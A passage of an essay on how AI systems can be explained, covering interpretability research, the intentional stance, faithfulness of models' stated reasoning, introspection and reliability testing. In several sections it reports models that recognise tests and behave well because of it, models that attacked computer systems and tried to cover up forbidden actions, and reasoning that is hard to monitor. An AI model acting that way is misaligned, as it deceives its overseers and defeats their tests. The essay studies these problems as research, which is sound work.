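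Researchers first train a second model to reproduce what the original model's neurons compute, using far more units, only a few of which are active at a time. They call these units features and give each a label, such as "Texas", based on the texts on which it is active. For a single prompt, they then calculate which features influenced which others and the output, discard those with little effect, and group the rest by meaning. The resulting diagram of steps is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they weaken or strengthen the activity in the original model that corresponds to a feature and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

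Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Their substitute contained 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The diagram showed both steps, and also a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

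If the answer depends on a step about Texas, replacing that step should change the answer predictably. Lindsey and colleagues took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". It named things that were not capitals when they instead suppressed the features for "say a capital". The Sacramento result is fairly strong evidence for the Texas step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain it.

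The method also showed things that few people would have guessed without looking inside the model. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", were often active before it began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a different last word in 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of them. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they can't say whether the model had no plan in the others or the substitute had failed to capture it.

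To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths. One gave an approximate sum of 92, and the other gave the last digit, 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Training had taught it to add and, separately, to imitate how people explain addition.

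The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one academic reference, the journal's volume number was 36 and the model had to supply the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as it should if the model uses the same feature for ordinary sums and for dates in references.

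These examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so each diagram includes error terms that nobody can interpret. It also takes as given the model's attention, the process that moves information from one word to another. The interesting step sometimes happens in attention, as it did when the model found the opposite of "small".

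In one experiment, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their natural strength to make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, so it is unclear whether the model ever works that way undisturbed. Some of the agreement between diagrams and experiments also comes from the set-up, because the technique fixes certain internal effects in advance. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the final output, which the set-up does not guarantee.

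### Explaining the machine or its substitute

For someone who thinks the mechanism explains, relying on the substitute is awkward because, if it works differently from the original, even a perfect account of it explains the wrong machine. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much is lost with a related substitute, the sparse autoencoder. Inserting one of the best then available into a single layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Later substitutes may do better, but the loss could easily include the behaviour that someone wants explained.

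Some researchers now think the detour was unnecessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its own early evidence. The most famous confusing neuron, in an image-recognition network called Inception v1, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now says it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. Cammarata attributes much of the network's remaining confusion to its design and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable, but after ordinary design improvements that left its size and training data unchanged, at least 99% of them were.

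Two studies of language models from the following month point the same way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if we look only at its inputs, but its output suggests a single job. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons can be described concisely and that people can predict when they will be active.

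Critics are unimpressed by the larger claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. It isn't obvious how one would calculate such a figure. But Hilton has a point even if the number is doubtful, because knowing what individual neurons do doesn't yet explain how billions of them work together.

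### How much creators think they understand

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own creations work. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an introduction to this research, quotes the passage in which he called the situation "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The history of aspirin suggests that this is an exaggeration, since people took the drug for decades before anyone knew how it worked. However, aspirin is a single molecule, and chemists knew its structure from the start.

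Since then two of the leading teams have given up complete understanding as their main goal. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Complete accounts had proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

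Another reason besides difficulty, Lindsey says, is that reading what a model writes is becoming a less dependable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic's models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

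The tools that now look most promising translate a model's internal activity into words. One, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that detects intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

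This is more modest than the original aim, but the mechanism view can still be right, because it concerns what makes an explanation true, and a partial account can be true. The change is a bigger problem for the hope that one complete description could answer everyone's questions. A team that can investigate only some things has to decide which questions matter, and that depends on who is asking.

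### What inspection has found that tests missed

Heather Douglas's standard, that an explanation should generate new and testable predictions, is a good way to judge all this work. The explanation of the modular addition network meets it. This was a case of grokking, in which the network's results on new examples barely improved for most of training and then jumped. Nanda and colleagues looked at the weights and found that the circles had been forming gradually before the jump. However, they knew what to look for because they had already taken the finished network apart, so this was not a forecast.

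The most important finding about a large model came from Anthropic's examination of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic used a method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which trains one copy of a model to turn a snapshot of its internal activity into text, and a second copy to reconstruct the snapshot from the text alone. The descriptions indicated that in some cases the model represented the situation as a test without saying so in anything it wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the finding with other methods.

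Behavioural tests are poorly suited to discovering that a model behaves well because it detects a test, since such a model would pass them, and adding more tests of the same sort would not help. The finding doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 would have behaved worse otherwise, but it gives the testers a reason to doubt their results that they could not have found in the results themselves.

One weakness of the method is that training rewards the two copies for reconstructing the snapshot, not directly for producing descriptions that are true or that people will read correctly. The copies could in principle settle on wording that works for them but misleads everyone else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and that AI agents given them did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These results suggest that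 the descriptions are useful, but give somewhat less assurance that any single description can be trusted.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on knowing the mechanism. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's earlier work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where a simple technique called steering was more effective than complex ones. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Researchers can steer a model while knowing only roughly where it represents a concept and almost nothing about the steps that lead to or from that concept.

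Sometimes it is better to look for the cause of a machine's behaviour in its training data than in the machine itself. *EIS II*, an essay on what interpretability is for, tells a parable about an image classifier that mistakes black people for gorillas. An attempt to fix it by analysing the network relies on an imperfect hypothesis, and the classifier starts labelling many gorillas as human. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training images, notices that hardly any show black people, and suggests adding more. Retraining mostly fixes the problem. Bob found a real cause that a full description of the trained network's weights might not have included.

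## The view that goals and reasons explain

People explained one another's behaviour long before anyone knew about neurons. If someone takes an umbrella out on a cloudy morning, we say they expect rain and want to stay dry. This explanation doesn't describe the parts of their brain or the steps it goes through, but it lets us predict that they will leave the umbrella at home tomorrow if the sky is clear. Some philosophers think we can explain and predict the behaviour of certain machines in the same way.

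### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, that an opponent might use to predict a chess computer's moves.

From the physical stance, we predict what a machine will do by applying the laws of nature to its physical state. For example, we can predict that a machine won't respond to typing if it isn't plugged in. In principle, we could also predict a chess move by tracing energy through the machine's circuits, but this would take an enormous amount of pointless work.

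When we take the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that each part works as designed. For example, we can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. Someone who knows a chess program's instructions can predict its move by following them.

From the intentional stance, we treat the machine as a rational agent. We decide what goals and information it has, then ask which move would be most rational, given the rules. If a chess computer can safely capture an undefended queen, we predict that it will, without needing to know anything about its program.

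Dennett thought opponents already needed this last strategy in 1971, because the best chess computers were "too complex for even their own designers" to predict from the design stance. He offered no measurements, and a designer with a spare computer could presumably have predicted a move by running a second copy of the program on the same position. But that would not help an opponent at the board, and it would not show why the program chose the move.

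Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a chess computer lets us explain and predict what it does, so he considered doubts about crediting it with beliefs misplaced. We could call them "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it really is one. That may be right where no other description works as well. But we could also often predict the credit scorer's decisions by saying that it wants its money back and believes debt is dangerous, even though three lines of arithmetic predict them better.

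### What training does to the two assumptions

As Dennett acknowledged, predictions from the intentional stance assume that the machine will work as designed and that its design is optimal, so that it will choose the most rational move.

The assumption that a system works as designed can fail when something breaks. Suppose a memory fault changes the scorer's output weight on h2 from -1 to 1. Applicant (4, 3, 1) now scores 1 + 1 = 2, and the bank lends. We could not have predicted this by thinking about what a sensible lender would want.

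It is also hard to say what "as designed" means for a trained machine. A radio engineer gives each part of a circuit a task that it can fail to perform, but nobody gave h2 a task. A scorer that refuses many good customers may be working as designed if the design is the weights that training produced, but it is faulty if the design is what the engineers had in mind, even if every calculation is correct.

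Dennett supported the assumption of optimal design in living things by appealing to natural selection. If we met creatures that had evolved on a distant planet, we could work out what they needed to do to survive and predict that they would generally do it. Training provides similar support for learning machines, because it adjusts their weights to improve performance on the training examples. But those examples may differ from the cases people care about.

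A standard example is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies. The wolves in its training photographs generally had snow behind them and the huskies did not, so the network used the snow to distinguish them. This rule was close to optimal for those photographs, but someone who reasoned from the network's apparent goal would wrongly expect it to recognise a husky in a snowy field.

We can keep the intentional stance by saying that the network believes snow indicates a wolf. Our predictions are then correct, but we would never have identified that belief by asking what a rational judge of wolves ought to think. Someone has to discover it by studying the network's mistakes or its training photographs. The stance therefore loses much of its appeal, which was that it let us predict a machine without investigating it.

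### Reasons that justify a decision

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), the philosopher John Zerilli uses the wolf example to defend the intentional stance. He is concerned with people who need to judge whether a machine's decision about them was justified, perhaps because they want to appeal. He argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, or something close to it, is often enough for this, provided it also lets us predict the machine's behaviour. The explanation need not be complete or follow the machine's actual steps. In the wolf example, we can reject the network's verdict once we learn that it relied on snow.

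One of his arguments is that we should expect the same kind of explanation from machines as from the people they replace. When a council bans tall buildings, we expect it to state the considerations that persuaded most of its members, not to provide scans of their brains. Human brains are at least as hard to understand as these networks, so demanding much deeper explanations from the networks would be strange without a special reason.

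He also argues that such explanations are useful in themselves because they are short and support predictions. His main example is a network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" would include those facts and any generalisations it had learned, such as that anyone over 21 whose offence is rated above 8 on a ten-point scale is a high risk. If the network associated criminality with being Hispanic and having a sibling once convicted for union picketing, a prisoner who was told this could challenge its decision without knowing the network's weights.

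This is persuasive about what an appeal requires, but attributing beliefs and desires to the network adds little to the explanation. Zerilli admits that the network's goal, to assign risk scores, is rather trivial. He also accepts that a brief, predictive explanation that mentions no beliefs or goals might serve just as well. The bank's statement that income must exceed debts by at least $20,000 is one such explanation. Adding that the scorer believes applicants below that threshold are bad risks would not help anyone who is refused.

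A more serious objection is that a reason can justify an output without having caused it. Suppose a network refuses a heavily indebted applicant because of their postcode, and the bank says the debts were the reason. The debts may be an excellent reason to refuse this applicant, but the bank's explanation hides a fault that will affect the next person with the same postcode, who may have no debts.

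Requiring an explanation to predict the machine's behaviour helps, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation is correct. Zerilli discusses a model that uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, but does not use race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores accurately. Zerilli calls such an explanation "in some measure misleading" but still valuable, and it would be valuable to someone investigating discrimination. It would still be wrong about what the model used, like the clerk's theory about weekly rent.

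Zerilli grants that engineers need deeper explanations to repair faults, and that knowing a machine's reason doesn't always tell us how to interpret it. A medical system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma recover unusually well. A doctor who knew only this might treat them less urgently, even though they probably recover well because hospitals treat them more aggressively.

His defence also assumes that the machines are too simple to have deceptive motives, so we can take their reasons in good faith. That assumption is reasonable for a network that scores prisoners, but it needs checking for language models, because they produce their own statements about their goals and reasons.

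### Whether language models have stable dispositions

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies the intentional stance to language models. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. This is often helpful, but it can be much harder with language models than with people or animals. Changing the context easily changes the beliefs we would ascribe to a model, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. For example, a model given a story about a reckless banker in its prompt may go on to act as the banker, while a person who reads the same story usually keeps their own views about money.

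Ascribing goals to a model is therefore useful only if something about the model stays the same from one context to another. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for this consistency. The models steered a drone through unpredictable wind, decided how urgently patients needed care, and divided money among investments. In each task they rated the risk from 0 to 100 and made choices, which the researchers sorted into five grades from cautious to aggressive. Comparing the ratings with the choices helps distinguish a model that overlooks a danger from one that notices it and accepts it.

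For each model and task, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve relating the rating to the choice, and used the curve's average height as a measure of risk attitude. Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Including it lowered the correlation between the drone ranking and each of the others from 1 to 0.33.

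We should be suspicious when a result becomes perfect only after researchers leave out the case that doesn't fit. Still, the agreement among the other five models is hard to attribute to chance. If the rankings were random, five models chosen in advance would come in the same order on all three tasks about once in 14,400 attempts. Choosing which of the six to drop after seeing the results raises this to at most once in 2,400.

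It is less clear that the drone task measures caution. The models rated the danger only after the flight, so the rating did not guide their moves. The measure of caution was how often they corrected for the wind compared with how often they moved forward, which may partly reflect how well they navigate.

How sharply a model's choices changed as its risk rating rose did not carry over from task to task, which also limits what we can predict from these attitudes. If one model is more cautious than another with patients, we have some reason to expect it to invest more cautiously too, but we can't tell how strongly it would react to a worsening market. Calling a model cautious doesn't explain much either. Sun and colleagues say that behaviour alone cannot show whether the differences come from the training text, the models' architecture or the human feedback used to train them.

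### Do a model's stated reasons match the causes?

We can often find out people's reasons by asking them. We can ask a language model too, and many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Such an account is faithful to the extent that it matches what produced the answer. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 was not faithful, although carrying the 1 is a valid way to justify the answer, 95.

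Many tests of faithfulness plant a hint in the question and check whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Each argument could look reasonable alone, but something other than the stated reasoning must have influenced at least one of the answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

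*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that shortened a model's written reasoning, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and reports that faithfulness varies a good deal with the combination of model, task and reasoning. Reasoning that appears faithful can also leave out an important factor, which makes the model hard to monitor.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had more encouraging results. It tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations helped for every model tested, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. This is the kind of evidence Zerilli asks for. It shows that the explanations contain information about how the models decide, but most of the errors remained, and a useful explanation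 can still omit or misstate a cause.

Faithfulness is difficult to measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain its answer may change how it reaches the answer. A model can also give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, so a single run is weak evidence.

A model's stated judgement may also fail to predict what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a model often did things that it called harmful when asked about them separately.

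### Can a model observe its own reasons?

A model can describe itself accurately without observing itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that had to report its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Another model could infer the temperature just as well by reading the same text.

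Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore required a model's report of its internal state to depend on that state as well as describe it accurately. The model must not simply have inferred the state from its own earlier output. The report also should not be a direct translation of an impulse into words, as when a model pushed towards the word "love" says that it is thinking about love.

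To test this, Lindsey steered models with the pattern of internal activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 identified the injected concept in only about 20% of trials, even with the injection at the right place and strength. The models may have made up the other details they gave about the experience.

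Another experiment tested what the model said about its intentions. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. So what a model says about its intentions can depend on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. But the model's claim was false here, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the pattern that led to the claim.

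Later work suggests that the 20% figure depends partly on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found similar abilities in an open model with 32 billion weights, and a suitable prompt raised its accuracy to as much as 84%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that affect whether a model reports tampering and where it says the tampering occurred. These results are promising, but a model that can notice an artificial disturbance may still not know why it refused a loan. The evidence on more ordinary questions is mixed. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, and another in which they had no special access to their own knowledge of language.

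Researchers can also train models to explain themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, 2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They tested whether the hint changed its answer, and trained copies of the model to predict the result. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

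| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Effect of a hint | Effect of altering internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |

Training made a very large difference, and the trained copy did better than a different model given the same training. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. But when the task was to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, the closely related Llama-3-8B did just as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage may therefore come from having similar internals. The trained copy also differs somewhat from the model it describes, because the researchers trained only the copy.

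A further difficulty is that a model keeps changing while it is trained to describe its own reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that there is no fixed answer key, because the correct explanation depends on how the model currently decides. Training can also teach a model to give correct reports without using the state it reports on, which *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls causal bypass. Intervening on the model during training reduced this problem. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned the behaviour they were trained in much earlier than they learned to report it faithfully, so for a while anyone relying on such a model's own account would be misled about preferences it already acted on.

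### When ascribed goals predict and when they mislead

We can best predict a machine's behaviour from the goals we ascribe to it when we know what it is good at and can work out what success requires. In a chess position with 20 or 30 legal moves, Zerilli thinks we can expect a competent program to choose one of the best four or so. This works only if we can tell which moves are good. A beginner facing a far stronger program can't, and so can predict confidently that the program will win but almost nothing about the moves it will make.

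Ascribing goals too freely misleads us. Dennett observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we usually suppose first that they hadn't heard something or wanted something else, and only later doubt their rationality. This is sensible with people because we know a great deal about what they want and what they can see or hear. But we can nearly always find some belief or goal that fits what an unfamiliar machine has just done, so such an ascription deserves little trust until it has correctly predicted something new.

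A long record of success may not settle which goal to ascribe to a network. If every wolf in a set of photographs stands in snow and no husky does, a network that looks for wolves and a network that looks for snow will classify them all the same way. A thousand more photographs of the same kind would make us more confident without helping us work out which network we have. One photograph of a husky in snow would help much more, but someone has to suspect that the network relies on snow before they think of trying it.

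## The view that tested reliability can stand in for explanation

On the view that reliability is enough, people can reasonably rely on a machine nobody can explain, provided it has done well in suitable tests. The tests wouldn't make the machine easier to understand, but often nobody would need to understand it. For example, someone who only wants photographs of wolves and huskies sorted correctly may not care whether the network uses the animals or the snow to tell them apart, as long as it stays accurate.

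The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in 2019 with examples from medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium for half a century to stabilise patients' moods without being certain why it works. But some treatments with a convincing explanation have done great harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concluded that careful testing is a better guide than a plausible theory when knowledge of causes is incomplete, and that rejecting the most accurate machine because it is opaque can lead to deaths.

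People have trusted paracetamol for decades, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *Justifiability and AI* that this trust rests largely on the trials and regulators behind the drug. Learning machines are harder to vouch for in one respect, because engineers may retrain a network within weeks or months, whereas paracetamol is the same molecule in every packet. Strictly speaking, each version of a network needs its own trial, but Wood and Rebera note that a new version can replace the old one before anyone has fully reviewed it.

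### When is someone justified in believing a machine?

The most developed version of the view is computational reliabilism, which *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) proposed for computer simulations. The paper begins with the sceptical worry that if people must check every step behind a result before they are justified in believing it, hardly anyone is justified in believing the result of a large simulation.

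Their answer adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. One good cup may be luck, but if it came from a reliable machine, the next cup will probably be good too. Likewise, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

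Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require someone to show that the process is reliable, using methods that are themselves reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is worthless if the supposedly random numbers it starts from are not random. They admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends. That is a real gap, but not a reason to prefer explanations, because an engineer who trusts an explanation of a network must also trust the method that produced it.

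They list four sources of evidence for reliability and consider verification and validation the strongest. Verification checks that the program computes what its mathematical model specifies, and validation checks the results against the world. For the credit scorer, verification would check that the program gives (4, 3, 1) a score of 0, while validation would check whether people with such scores fail to repay.

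Researchers can also use robustness analysis, which means building models with different structures and checking whether their results agree. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed populations in different areas linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the second, 5 to 10% more of the population fell ill because it assumed that people within an area mix evenly. The comparison therefore gives us more reason to trust the timing than the size. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the models share a flaw. For example, ten networks trained on the same photographs of wolves might agree because they had all learned to identify wolves by the snow in the pictures.

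The remaining sources are the past successes and failures of the techniques, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek warn that a technique with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic, although climate scientists must rely heavily on it where validation data are scarce.

### Why accuracy is not enough

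*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to learning machines and argues that a high test score does not make a machine reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish "criminals" from "non-criminals", and it scored 0.954 on a common measure of accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve, so the original score did not come simply from fitting noise.

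Durán still rejects the network, because whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime. A reliable system must perform well technically, make proper use of scientific concepts and expertise, and produce results that survive scrutiny by the relevant communities. For example, when a system called BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, scientists then debated whether the drug might expose some patients to other infections.

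These requirements make the view more sensible but harder to apply. Durán leaves open how to weigh the different kinds of evidence when they conflict, as they do for the face classifier. We can dismiss its score because we already know a good deal about crime and faces. In a field where nobody knows which features ought to matter, an evaluator would have much less basis for deciding whether to trust a score.

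The philosopher Emily Sullivan makes a related claim about using models to understand the world. She argues that our understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the features a model relies on with the thing we want to understand. Even a simple model can therefore leave us without understanding, and a complex one need not. The credit scorer's penalty for owing a lot after a recent move is clear, but the bank can't tell from the formula whether moving causes people to default or merely tends to follow a divorce or a lost job. Sullivan's claim only partly supports reliabilists, because we need to know roughly which features a model uses before we can look for evidence about them.

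### Opaque experts and other routes to the same ends

We already trust people whose minds are opaque. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses this point against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who thinks that scientists can rationally trust a classification only if someone can explain the criteria behind it. Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She can point to plaques in the brain, describe her training on thousands of scans and cite her accuracy so far, but she can't be sure that nothing irrelevant influenced her. If this uncertainty made her untrustworthy, we couldn't trust any scientist.

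Peters argues that, besides establishing a good record, developers must have experts check a model, design it together with scientists, keep monitoring it, and provide sufficiently faithful explanations. The two cases also differ in ways that favour the neuroradiologist. Her colleagues have similar minds and training, so they know roughly how radiologists go wrong. A second radiologist may also catch her mistake, but if a thousand hospitals use the same network, they may all make the same mistake.

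Another argument is that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other goals. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises a paper by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. She argues that the term "interpretability" is poorly defined, and that we should focus on the goals behind it, such as fairness, and consider every means of reaching them. For instance, a bank could test its model for one kind of discrimination without examining the weights, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Krishnan adds that a causal account of a network may not supply the reasons people are looking for.

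Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability, and this caution seems right. The test with names would find only discrimination someone had thought to look for, so a machine that discriminated by postcode would pass it.

### What the view concedes about opacity

Durán and Formanek accept that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, in Humphreys's sense, but hold that people can still be justified in believing the results. The disagreement is therefore about what justification requires, and a reliabilist can accept that the machine is as opaque as it seems.

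The physicists at the Large Hadron Collider could use such an argument. They could keep a random sample of the collisions their network marked for discarding, check them with a slower program they trusted, and see how often the network had marked an interesting one. If it rarely had, they would have good reason to use it. But they would not learn from the check why the network made its mistakes or how to correct them. A record of reliability can replace an explanation when people are deciding whether to rely on a result, but it is a poor substitute when they want to repair the machine or learn something about physics.

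### Conditions the tests did not cover

A machine's past accuracy can stop being a good guide to its future accuracy even if the machine stays the same, because the mix of cases can change. Suppose a credit scorer classifies 97% of settled applicants correctly but only 60% of recent movers. If one applicant in ten has recently moved, the scorer is right about 93% of the time. At a new branch near a university, where six in ten have recently moved, it is right about 75% of the time.

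IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had a similar problem. It succeeded in the American market, but Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best judgement. (The clinicians may sometimes have been wrong, of course.)

The reliabilist can reply that nobody should have expected the record to transfer. Durán says systems may be reliable only locally. London would restrict each machine to the tasks people have validated it on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. The bank could report accuracy separately for settled applicants and recent movers, and test the scorer again before opening the new branch.

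This is a good reply when people know which differences between cases matter, but with an opaque machine they often don't. Ratti points out that changing a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make a network perform worse, so two cases that look the same to us may be quite different for the machine. Wood and Rebera add that users who don't know which mistakes are possible may be unable to set sensible limits on a system's use. An explanation would include what the machine responds to, which helps people judge whether a new case resembles the tested ones. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medicine as a problem to the extent that it threatens practical purposes, such as making sure that a model works beyond its original setting.

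The bank also never finds out whether applicant (4, 3, 1) would have repaid, because it didn't lend them the money. It could fill this gap in its records by lending to a random sample of people below the threshold, but it would have to accept the losses.

Even a long test record may be weak evidence about rare disasters, which Humphreys calls statistically insignificant but serious errors. If a machine passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the usual 95% confidence level still allows a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 failures in a million decisions. This matters most when no person checks the output. Justin Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments in medicine found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that nobody can explain. Doctors who check a machine's advice may still want some explanation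 of it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and machines more accurate together.

### Machines that recognise a test

A machine, whether or not it learns, may also do well in tests because it recognises them. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted, so the cars did very well in the laboratory. Anthropic's examination of Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that language models can also recognise tests, without anyone programming them to do so.

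Such machines are correctly classed as unreliable under Durán's definition, which requires a tendency to produce correct results over an appropriate range of cases, not just a good track record. The Volkswagens had no tendency to run cleanly on the road. But the definition doesn't include a way to find out whether a machine has the required tendency.

A reliabilist can answer that we need better tests. Researchers discovered the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without reading the software. Similarly, a company could check a random sample of the work a language model does for real customers. If the model can't tell which tasks are in the sample, it can't behave well only on those.

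This works for faults that appear often and do limited damage. A diesel car pollutes on every trip, but a model might misbehave only when it has an unusual opportunity, and the consequences might be as bad as those of Wiener's war machine. In such cases it would be sensible to look inside the model as well, for evidence such as signs that it represents a situation as a test. A reliabilist could treat the tool that finds these signs as another instrument whose reliability needs checking. But that would be a considerable concession, since Durán presents the theory as not depending on revealing a machine's internal workings.

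### What a refused applicant is owed

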